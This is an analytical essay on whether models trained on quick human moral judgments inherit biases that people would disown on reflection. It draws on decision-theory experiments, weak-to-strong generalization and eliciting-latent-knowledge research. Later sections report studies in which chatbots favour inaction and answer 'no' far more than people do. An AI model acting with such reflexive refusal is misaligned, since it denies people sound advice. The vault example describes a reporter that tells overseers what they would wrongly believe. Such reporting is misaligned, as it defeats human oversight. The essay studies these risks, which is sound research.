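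Other differences between paired questions are easier to defend. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) use pairs to measure omission bias, a preference for not acting even when that leads to opposite outcomes. They found it in all eight language models they tested. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The friend waits for an instruction in the first version, but will kill the deer unless someone intervenes in the second. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should give the instruction in the first version and not intervene in the second. Someone who doesn't act in either version lets the deer live in the first and die in the second, which Lee, Song and colleagues count as omission bias.

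But a person could do neither on principle, for instance because they think causing a death needs a stronger justification than standing by while someone else causes one. The paired questions show that the person's answer depends on who has to act, but not whether the person would want it to after reflection.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Ritov and Baron regarded reluctance to vaccinate as an omission bias. In their view, people often have good reason to distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it, but here they apply the distinction where it is irrelevant.

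One of their results fits this account especially well. Participants became even more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that a "risk group" of children was more likely to die from the vaccine, although the overall death rate had not changed and no test could identify the group. Learning of a risk group for deaths from the disease had no such effect. It is normally sensible to find out whether a child is at special risk before acting, but here nobody could, so the information should not have changed anything. Many parents would probably drop this extra reluctance if someone explained this to them.

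The basic reluctance is harder to classify. The main argument against it is that the same child faces both risks. A child who could understand the choice would presumably want the lower chance of dying and wouldn't care whether a vaccine or a virus was the cause. A parent who finds this convincing will treat the earlier refusal as a mistake.

Other parents might defend their reluctance to vaccinate. Philippa Foot and many later philosophers have argued that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. Many legal systems make a similar distinction, and Baron and Ritov note that many countries have no law against failing to rescue someone. A parent could also argue that the vaccine may kill a child who would have survived the flu. Participants seem to have cared about this, because their reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine would kill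 only children who would have died of the flu anyway.

Baron and Ritov suggest an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. People may count deaths from the vaccine as a loss and prevented flu deaths as a separate gain, and the instruction may have led them to treat all the deaths as one total. But one would also expect this result from parents who object to killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

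The distinction between doing and allowing may not support refusal, though. Its defenders mostly have in mind cases of harming one person to help another, but here every child's chance of survival improves. Most parents would agree to an operation less dangerous than the illness it treated. After more thought, a parent who appeals to the distinction might stop relying on it in this case, or might conclude that parents have a special responsibility for what they do to their own children.

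People differ when they compare an act and an omission directly. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment about John, a tennis player who planned to make an opponent ill by recommending a salad dressing to which the opponent was allergic. In one ending John recommends it, and in another the opponent chooses it first and John says nothing. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse by recommending it, and the other 23 saw no difference.

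Some researchers doubt that the vaccination results show a bias at all. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) challenges the claims that reluctant parents have a general preference for inaction and that they are biased. Asch, Baron and colleagues studied actual decisions in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), mailing a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against whooping cough vaccination. Baron and Ritov report that omission bias in this research was correlated with mothers' resistance to the vaccine. But parents making real decisions may also disbelieve the official figures, and a false belief about a vaccine's risk is a factual mistake, whatever the parent's values.

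Most of this evidence consists of single answers, so it can't show how many of the reluctant people would change their minds. Researchers have to let people reconsider to find that out.

### Experiments that let people reconsider

The most careful reconsideration experiments concern choices between gambles, because there the rules that people might want to follow are precise. Many of these experiments go back to a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the version in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, people first choose between these two options:

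- $1 million for certain
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

They then choose between these:

- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people take the certain million in the first pair and the riskier gamble in the second. If u measures how much someone values each amount (in millions), preferring the certain million means that

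u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring the safer gamble in the second pair requires the same inequality, so no values of u can justify switching. Switching violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that an outcome shared by both options should not affect the choice.

Savage himself switched when Allais presented him with such a problem in 1952. After thinking it over, he changed his answer, and he later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought switching was reasonable, so someone who agreed with him could give Savage's original answer and stand by it.

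In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would side with Savage. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed each an argument for the opposite position, and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that participants also often kept their violations in later experiments with larger samples and real payments.

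Nielsen and Rehbeck used a different procedure and reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first decided whether to have their choices made according to various rules. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C. Participants then chose between gambles that tend to produce violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

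Participants selected the six standard rules about 85% of the time and reversed versions about 10% of the time. Wanting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Of the 468 violations, participants resolved 47% by changing their choices and 13% by dropping the rule, and left 37% inconsistent. For the rule closest to Savage's, they changed their choices in only 34% of cases and dropped the rule in 16%.

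An unchanged answer in this experiment doesn't always mean the person endorsed it. In a version where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, probably because they were getting tired.

A changed answer isn't always a correction either. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of the experiment online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations. Those who had selected the reversed rule, which made no sense, also changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those with above-average scores did both about equally often. Some of the revisions may therefore come from deference or confusion.

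Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, compared each person's choices with one another instead of with an abstract rule. They asked 596 students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several formats. When a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also asked about some pairs that already matched, to see how often people change an answer just because someone questions it.

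The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later made 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs consistent and changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. Over both sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The exception was the rule that a safe investment someone has already turned down should not affect a later choice. Students broke it about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%), so some of them may really have rejected it.

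When students explained their revisions, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues read the second explanation as a sign that deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. It could also mean that the procedure gave them new preferences, in which case their first answers were not mistakes when they gave them.

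If reconsideration uncovers stable preferences, people who do it twice should reach similar answers. Students' final choices matched across the two sessions only slightly more often than their initial choices did, 72.2% of the time compared with 68.1%. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, final choices matched 77.7% of the time and initial choices 72.5%.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favored the rules. A sensible rule may look more attractive next to its absurd opposite, and nothing in that design drew attention to reasons for breaking the rule. The researchers therefore left out the reversed rules, let participants revise any choice, whether or not it conflicted with a rule, and showed the possible payoffs of both gambles side by side. Participants could then see, for example, that the gamble with the better overall odds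 had a 20% chance of paying nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting such an outcome has a reason to break the rule.

Support for the four rules now ranged from about 40% to 83%. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nielsen and Rehbeck, who studied only violations by people who had selected the rule. But the difference suggests that the number of mistakes researchers find depends a good deal on how they ask people to reconsider.

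### Biases that survive reflection

Biases can persist even when experts reflect carefully. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers trolley problems, which ask whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. They varied the order of these cases and the wording of a version of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, which they also gave participants.

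The philosophers' answers depended on order and wording at least as much as those of other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider variations of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who reported expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

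This doesn't show that the philosophers endorsed the influence of order, and most would presumably reject it if they knew about it. But each of them saw the cases in only one order, so they couldn't compare their answers with those they would have given in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could detect the effect only by comparing groups. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study, by contrast, saw their own conflicting answers side by side and often revised them.

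A considered judgment can therefore still contain a framing effect or an unreflective bias. If a parent refuses the vaccine again after thinking for an hour, the second refusal is better evidence of a settled view than the first, but the parent may still not have made the comparison that would have changed their mind. Many studies that compare quick and slow judgments vary how long people have to think, which is only one part of reflecting well.

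### Different reflections, different answers

There may also be no single answer to what a person would endorse on reflection. In the 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what they would value under ideal conditions, such as full information and unlimited time to think. Many different conditions could count as ideal, and a person might reach different conclusions under each. Carlsmith argues that it is hard to say what would make one set of conditions the right one.

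The reluctant parent could spend a month with families who lost an unvaccinated child to the disease, or with families who lost a child to the vaccine. Either month would teach the parent something true and important, but the two might lead to opposite conclusions. Hearing from both groups wouldn't necessarily solve this, since the order could affect the parent's judgment, as it did the philosophers'.

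A defender of reflective endorsement can hope that people's answers would converge if they reflected for long enough and heard from everyone. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, and so far there is only modest evidence that they would. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study became slightly more consistent between sessions, but they went through the same procedure twice, so the result is little evidence about whether different procedures would lead to the same answers.

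Another reply is to choose the procedure using people's present values. Most parents would want to learn accurate risks and hear the best arguments, and would reject conclusions they reached through exhaustion or manipulation. Those preferences rule out many bad procedures. But people's ideas about how to reflect can be as hasty as their other judgments, and to correct those ideas by further reflection, they would again have to choose a procedure.

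The defender can also accept that some questions have no settled answer. A label would then be a mistake only if the person would reject it under every acceptable procedure, and a settled view only if they would keep it under every one. Penalizing foreign names would probably still be a mistake for nearly all raters, since it is hard to think of a fair procedure that would lead them to defend it. For some parents, refusing the vaccine would be neither a mistake nor a settled view.

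This last reply seems the most defensible, but it makes a value predictor harder to score. Suppose a model disagrees with its raters on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If one way of reflecting would lead the raters to side with the model on all 100, the model is 10 percentage points more accurate than they are. If another, equally reasonable way would lead them to side with it on only 50, the model is no more accurate than they are, and its PGR is 0.

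## The argument that a value predictor would learn bias

The argument that a value predictor would copy people's biases has four premises:

1. Ordinary judgments depart from reflective endorsement in patterned ways.
2. A capable model can represent those patterns.
3. Training on ordinary judgments rewards the model for reproducing them.
4. Nothing else in training favors the answer people would endorse on reflection.

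If all four are true, the model will predict the biased answer.

The same argument applies to the experiments with small supervisor models, and there it was only partly right. Students copied many of their supervisors' errors, but the largest students copied the fewest. Perhaps large models had trouble representing the odd errors of small ones, which would make premise 2 partly false. In that case, a value predictor will do worse than the large students did, because a language model can probably represent human errors more easily than a small model's. Or perhaps pretraining had already made the correct answers easy to find, which would make premise 4 partly false. Then a value predictor might do just as well, provided that pretraining text favors reflective answers as it favored correct ones.

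### Biases that depend on the text

Premise 1 requires only that people's judgments include some patterns most raters would disown, such as judging liars more harshly if they have foreign names. It can be true even if some odd-looking judgments aren't mistakes.

The pattern also has to depend on something the model receives. If raters are harsher late in the day and the model receives only the stories, the time of day acts as random noise. A name is part of the story, so a model can learn how raters react to it.

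Bias can enter through the stories as well as the labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* points out that weak teachers and the unlabeled data they work on often both have systematic biases, such as those tied to demographic factors. Suppose that characters with foreign names tell the worst lies in the training stories. A model could then predict how serious a lie is more accurately by using the character's name, even if every rater judged every story fairly.

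Developers can correct for some biases once they know about them. Most research on learning from biased data assumes a known bias, such as lower accuracy for a particular minority group. Burns and colleagues consider their own problem harder because nobody knows the supervisor's bias in advance. Value labels probably contain both known and unknown biases. Psychologists have described some in detail, but others may be so common that nobody has noticed them.

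### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Imitation saliency, or how easily a model can copy its supervisor's way of answering, was probably low in the OpenAI experiments. The large models had not been pretrained to predict how a small language model would answer a science question, so to copy the small model's errors, they had to work out the pattern of those errors from the labels.

When the supervisors are people, pretraining has already taught the model much of what it needs to predict their judgments. To predict the next word of an advice column, a court report or an angry comment, a model often has to predict how people judge one another, including how a name or an accent affects them. Fine-tuning could then connect what the model has learned about human judgment to its answers, without having to build a model of the raters from nothing.

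Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their experiments with altered labels support the warning, since pretraining didn't stop students from quickly learning the errors on long prompts.

The similarity between supervisor and student could also reduce the gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75% because the two know different things, so the student can combine what it learns with what it already knew. A model pretrained on human writing probably shares many blind spots with human raters, so combining their knowledge may help less.

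The reward modeling result doesn't fit this picture so well. The students closed only about a tenth of the gap. If large models could represent people's preferences so easily, a small model's rough imitation of those preferences might have been enough to bring them out. This may be a special case, because preferences between chatbot responses may depend on details that everyday writing rarely discusses. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model will reproduce human judgment from only a weak signal of it.

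Few experiments have used people as the weak supervisors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one where the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators labeled 48 pairs to serve as examples, and 53.8% of those labels were correct. On test pairs, the annotators were right about 60% of the time. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, the same accuracy as with correct labels. When the researchers instead put the annotators' labels in the model's prompt, the model did not show its full ability.

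The model may have learned the annotators' stereotypes about how men and women write. But the labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance, so they may just have contained very little information about the task. The researchers also used prompting, which leaves the model unchanged, so fine-tuning on thousands of quick judgments could have a different effect.

Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check, in which third graders would supervise today's strongest models to see whether the results resemble those with small supervisor models. For a value predictor, the supervisors could be adults who answer in a hurry.

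### The human simulator

The worry that a model will learn to predict people's answers is older than the weak-to-strong experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera could look good on video.

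The predictor presumably represents the tampering, since it needs to take it into account to predict the video. The developer would like to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The argument that this could fail goes as follows:

1. The reporter's training answers come from people, so the developer uses simple scenes in which people can tell what happened.
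2. The developer hopes to get a direct translator. This is a reporter that takes the predictor's picture of the scene, including what the camera doesn't show, and puts it in human terms.
3. Training could instead produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.
4. In the simple scenes, both reporters give the same correct answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them.
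5. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports that it is safe, because that is what a person would believe.
6. If people make a systematic mistake in the training answers, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't. The simulator then fits the data better, and training favors it.

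Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistaken answers aside, because training could select the simulator even without them, for example if it is the simpler program. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of a few kinds of moving objects. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, and training that favors simple models would select it.

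The mistakes in step 6 are the main concern for a value predictor, because ordinary judgments contain systematic mistakes. A human simulator would judge the liar with the foreign name as harshly as the raters do, while the counterpart of the direct translator would give the judgment the raters would stand by.

The comparison with the vault is imperfect, though. Christiano and colleagues consider only factual questions with clear answers. They can argue that the predictor represents hidden tampering because tampering affects what the camera shows. What raters would think after a month of reflection has no similar effect on their quick answers. A language model would have to learn about it from other text, such as apologies, retractions and long arguments that changed someone's mind. It is therefore less certain that a value predictor represents what raters would think on reflection.

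A value predictor built from a language model would almost certainly start with a model of people to draw on, because a language model learns to predict human writing before it sees any value labels. Christiano and colleagues consider the possibility that the reporter reuses the predictor's model of human behavior, and find this almost inevitable if the developer trains both together. They give it little attention because a reporter could also learn to simulate people without that help.

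A preference for simple models could weaken a bias or strengthen it. A rule that ignores names is simpler than one that penalizes some of them, so the preference would help a model avoid that prejudice. But reflection often makes a judgment more complicated. Someone might say at once that lying is always wrong, then think about it and allow lies that hide a refugee or keep a birthday party secret. In this case the quick answer is simpler, so the preference would favor it.

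### Two questions with the same labels

Premise 3 is true almost by definition when the labels record only what raters said. Whether reproducing them is a mistake depends on which of these questions the developer wants to answer:

- What would people say?
- What would they endorse after reflecting well?

A model meant to predict what people would say is correct when it reproduces their biases. For example, a company that wants to know how the public will react to an advertisement would get a worse forecast if the model left out the public's prejudices. But the same labels are a flawed measure of the right answer if the model is meant to predict what people would endorse.

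Rewording the instruction doesn't determine which question the model learns to answer. In their prompting experiments, Burns and colleagues asked models to respond with 1 if someone's excuse was valid, or if a judgment about a person was correct, without mentioning what people would say. But if a developer used these instructions while fine-tuning a model on raters' quick answers, the model would learn to treat an excuse as "valid" when raters quickly accept it.

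With cross-entropy, we can calculate how much worse a model scores if it gives the reflective answer instead. Suppose 70% of raters quickly call a certain lie serious when the liar has a foreign name, but only 50% would do so on reflection. Write q for the quick share and r for the reflective share. A model that predicts r has an average extra penalty of

q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

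which is zero only when r equals q. Here it is 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.082 per case. This is small, but it adds up over many cases.

Training can be roughly modeled as a Bayesian comparison of a fair rule with a biased one. If pretraining makes the fair rule a million times more likely at the start, about 170 labeled cases of this kind would cancel that advantage on average (ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, and 13.8 / 0.082 ≈ 170). If one story in 20 involves a foreign name, this takes about 3,400 labels. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, and a developer can stop early, but a preference for reflective answers would still have to be very strong to persist after training on a large set of biased labels.

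Christiano and colleagues describe a similar limit as a margin of error. If training favors the honest reporter when the labels are perfect, it will still do so when a small number of them are wrong. They calculate that an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe for a reporter that needs 10,000 examples. They are fairly optimistic about making factual labels good enough, for instance by using only the answers people are confident about. Selecting for confidence would help less with value judgments, because people can be very confident in a biased answer.

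### What a high score on preference data means

Preference datasets also leave it unclear whether a model has learned to predict what people choose or what they would endorse. The "correct" labels in the reward modeling experiments were people's own choices, so a student with a PGR of 1 would predict those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. That result wouldn't show that the student had come any closer to predicting what people would endorse.

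A high score could even go to the wrong student. Suppose people have made 1,000 comparisons and would reverse 100 of them after reflection. A small supervisor matches 800 of the recorded choices, and the strong ceiling matches all 1,000. Two students could then score as follows:

| Student | Recorded choices matched | PGR | Reflective choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every recorded choice | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
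| Predicts every reflective choice | 900 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The student that predicts what people would endorse gets half the PGR of the one that copies every bias.

Low scores don't show that a student has avoided bias either. The students in the OpenAI experiment scored low on reward modeling because they mostly failed to predict people's choices, biased or not.

Yao and colleagues also used preference data, about whether chatbot responses were helpful and harmless, to test checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. A checkpoint's success depended closely on how well a linear classifier could identify the preferred response from the model's internal activations. For one model on the harmlessness data, this accounted for about 90% of the variation in success between checkpoints. Pretraining had evidently made the preferences in these datasets easier to read from the model. But the researchers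 checked the classifier against the datasets' own labels, so they could not tell whether later checkpoints also better represented what people would endorse.

### How pretraining could favor reflection

Premise 4, that nothing else in training favors the reflective answer, is the easiest to challenge. Pretraining text contains plenty of prejudice, but also criticism of prejudice, moral philosophy, court decisions that overturn earlier ones, and letters in which people regret what they said. A model that predicts all this well has to represent some of the ways people's views change when they reflect. Quick labels might then be enough to show the model what kind of judgment to make, and it could use what it learned in pretraining to make that judgment.

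The essay *Alignment By Default* explores a broader version of this idea, that a powerful model might learn human values from unlabeled data. It estimates only about a 10% chance that AI development on its current course would lead to aligned AI in this way. One objection is that the same model would also represent what various groups of people say about values, and labels from people would match those statements better than they match the values themselves.

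Weak-to-strong research offers the optimist some support. Larger students copied fewer errors, as one would expect if better pretraining helped them resist bad labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes how this could work in a simple neural network. A task has an easy part and a hard part, and the teacher can learn only the easy one. The student has already learned the hard part by pretraining on various related tasks. It then learns the easy part from the teacher's labels, so it knows both, although too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard part.

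For a value predictor, the easy part might be knowing how to use the rating scale, and the hard part knowing which considerations people would reject after reflection. The teacher in this analysis only lacks the hard part, whereas biased raters also add a pattern to the ratings that pretraining may have made easy for the model to learn.

Burns and colleagues also found that training a model on flawed labels can make the right answers easier to find inside it. On some of the language tasks, they trained a linear classifier on correct labels to read answers from a large model's final activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time with the original model and 78% with a version fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the answers the model gave after training on weak labels, so its output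 didn't show everything it represented.

If value predictors behave the same way, a biased one might still represent the fair answer. But the researchers needed correct labels to train the classifier that found the correct answers. A developer would have to use considered judgments instead, including any biases that remain in them.

### Competing concepts

A representation of the reflective answer isn't enough by itself. Training also has to select it over other concepts that fit the labels.

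In Yao and colleagues' theory, the student starts from the most prominent direction in its pretraining data, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how well that direction matches the right answer. In their simulations, the student outperformed its supervisor only when ρ was above a threshold. If the most prominent pattern in writing about morality is what people usually say, a value predictor would start from there, and that might be too far from what people would endorse for the predictor to outperform its supervisor.

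Models' answers often do follow a prominent feature instead of the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting accurate answers from a model without labels, or with labels only for much easier questions. One task was to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two candidates. Adding a note that some character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

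In another test, the models judged statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for truth and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the models were asked which statements were true, the answers from nearly every method matched the political labels better than the truth labels.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test training on weak labels, which give at least some information about the intended question. But a model could easily learn to predict agreement with another person or political leaning instead of a reflective moral judgment, and biased labels might make that more likely.

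A standard that pretraining hardly covers is also hard to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a test in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The label-free method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with what a model has learned about good poems. Labels would easily have taught the model this rule, but labels based on people's quick judgments would mostly contradict a moral view that few people have reached yet.

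### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues suspected that pretraining had made their tasks too easy. The strong models had probably seen similar questions with good human answers, for instance on online forums. The researchers call this pretraining leakage. It could make the results look better than they would be for superhuman abilities, which may never appear directly in the training text and may be harder to bring out.

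An experiment with images tested whether students can succeed without leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the students were linear classifiers trained on features from DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. Trained on AlexNet's labels, one student reached 60.7% against a strong ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 0.58. Another student, which used features from a better DINO model, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability even when pretraining included no examples of the answers.

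Leakage partly helps a value predictor, which is meant to predict what people would stand by, because people have written down many judgments they reached after careful thought. If pretraining text contains good discussions of whether someone's name should affect how we judge them, a real value predictor would benefit from them too, so their presence wouldn't make an experiment misleading.

But the text also contains the supervisors' mistakes. In the language experiments, the pretraining text contained many correct answers to science questions and probably very few of the small models' errors, so leakage mostly helped the students. For moral questions, the same text contains both quick judgments and considered ones, and the quick ones may well be more common. Few people have had time to think for long about new questions, such as what an AI companion owes a lonely user. People's considered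 judgments on these questions may be as hard to elicit as the superhuman abilities that worried Burns and colleagues.

### Natural concepts and human values

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their plan for aligning superhuman models depends on assumptions like the optimist's. One is that the concepts people care about will be natural to future models. They hope that a model will have a concept such as honesty that applies to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood as much as the model, and that developers will be able to elicit it. They think researchers should test this rather than assume it.

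Their goal is a model that can do alignment research without causing a catastrophe. They also assume that developers can build one without first having to "solve human values", which would mean settling hard philosophical questions about what people value and how to combine different people's values. The abilities they want to elicit include judging whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a model followed its instructions and whether code is secure. People disagree about some of these cases, but much less than about abortion or how to treat animals. A value predictor can't avoid such disagreements, because its purpose is to predict what people would think about them.

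Reflective endorsement also seems less likely than honesty to be a single natural concept. It varies from person to person and may depend on how someone reflects. A model could represent several versions of it, none as prominent as what people usually say.

Premise 4 is false as stated, since pretraining text does contain reflection. But the argument would still work if the labels influenced the model more than whatever favors the reflective answer. Whether they do probably depends on the bias. Prejudice against foreign names may be relatively easy to overcome, because so many writers condemn it and the fair rule is simpler. A bias that most writers share and few have criticized would be much harder, since both the labels and the pretraining text would favor it.

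## Biases in models that learned from ordinary moral judgments

Existing language models offer a partial test of whether people's labels outweigh whatever in pretraining favors reflection. A model can pick up a bias from its pretraining text, from the preference training that turns it into a chatbot, or from moral judgments that a developer uses directly as labels. A value predictor would be trained on such labels, but most experiments have used chatbots, in which the effects of pretraining and preference training are hard to separate.

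### Chatbots that prefer inaction

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a person would. The first of their four studies compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Thirteen of the 22 problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit assisted dying or expose wrongdoing. The other nine set a person's own interests against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought.

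In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. People also have this omission bias, as the reluctance to vaccinate suggests.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems, though mostly when altruism required no action. One question was about leaving a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

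Cheung and colleagues then varied the wording so that "yes" could stand for either option. In one example, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question is either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it instead of helping. Anyone with a settled view should answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, but most of the models leaned towards "no" in both. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between such versions, while the four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

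The omission bias looks like a human bias that training amplified. The bias towards "no" can't have arisen that way, because people hardly have it. Training on human preferences can evidently also lead a model to make mistakes that its supervisors don't make.

### The training stage responsible

To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with two fine-tuned versions, one trained as a chatbot and one, called Centaur, trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, but the other two did not. This suggests that the biases come from preference training, or another part of chatbot fine-tuning, rather than from the pretraining text.

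A simple calculation shows how preference training could enlarge a bias. Suppose raters prefer the reply that advises against acting 60% of the time. The usual reward model represents this as a difference in reward of log(0.6/0.4), or log 1.5. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards while staying close to the original model. The best compromise gives each reply a probability proportional to

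(original probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly the training penalizes departures from the original model. If the original model gave both replies equal probability, the odds of advising against action become 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the chatbot does so 60% of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it advises against acting 98% of the time.

Cheung and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it affects how far their result generalizes. A value predictor trained with cross-entropy on the raters' answers minimizes its loss by predicting 60%, so it would copy the bias at its original size. The bias would still grow if the developer always used the predictor's most likely answer, since that turns 60% into 100%.

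The yes-no bias may have grown because raters who read one reply at a time can't notice that the chatbot would also have said "no" to the opposite question. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a chatbot's responses is not enough to detect such biases, and recommended using systematic tests from cognitive psychology to check for inconsistency.

Other evidence suggests that preference training shapes moral answers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) surveyed models on scenarios that included some with no clearly right answer. Most models were unsure about these. Four large proprietary models with extensive preference training were confident, kept their answers when the wording changed, and tended to agree with one another. Those models differed from the rest in other ways, such as size, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between versions of the same model.

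Even the Llama comparison covers only one model family. A model that has only been pretrained may also answer so erratically that a bias is hard to see. Centaur's result is harder to dismiss, because its fine-tuning data came from people. But since people show some omission bias in moral dilemmas, a model that predicted them perfectly should have shown some too. Experiments on other topics may have taught Centaur little about moral dilemmas.

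### Words, positions and verdicts

A model that keeps answering "no" may be rejecting a proposal, favoring the word "no", or favoring whichever option comes last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers from ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Some models were tested with several amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations.

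In each dilemma, one option does more good overall but breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses this option when "yes" endorses it, as in "do you approve?", and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it, as in "do you oppose?". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an option, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes the option. Its stance is 0.2, slightly in favor, and its bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". An evaluator who asked only whether it approved would conclude that it was against the option.

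Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of options, which separates bias due to the word from bias due to its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with −0.70 coming from the word and −0.21 from the position. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for which verdict, the model didn't clearly favor either verdict, so its apparent reluctance to approve was almost entirely a reaction to the word "no" and its position in the list.

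By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 on the usual yes-no test, not clearly different from zero. With the neutral letters, it leaned strongly (+0.42) towards the affirmative answer to whichever question it got. It would have appeared to be among the least biased models in a check that only reverses the question.

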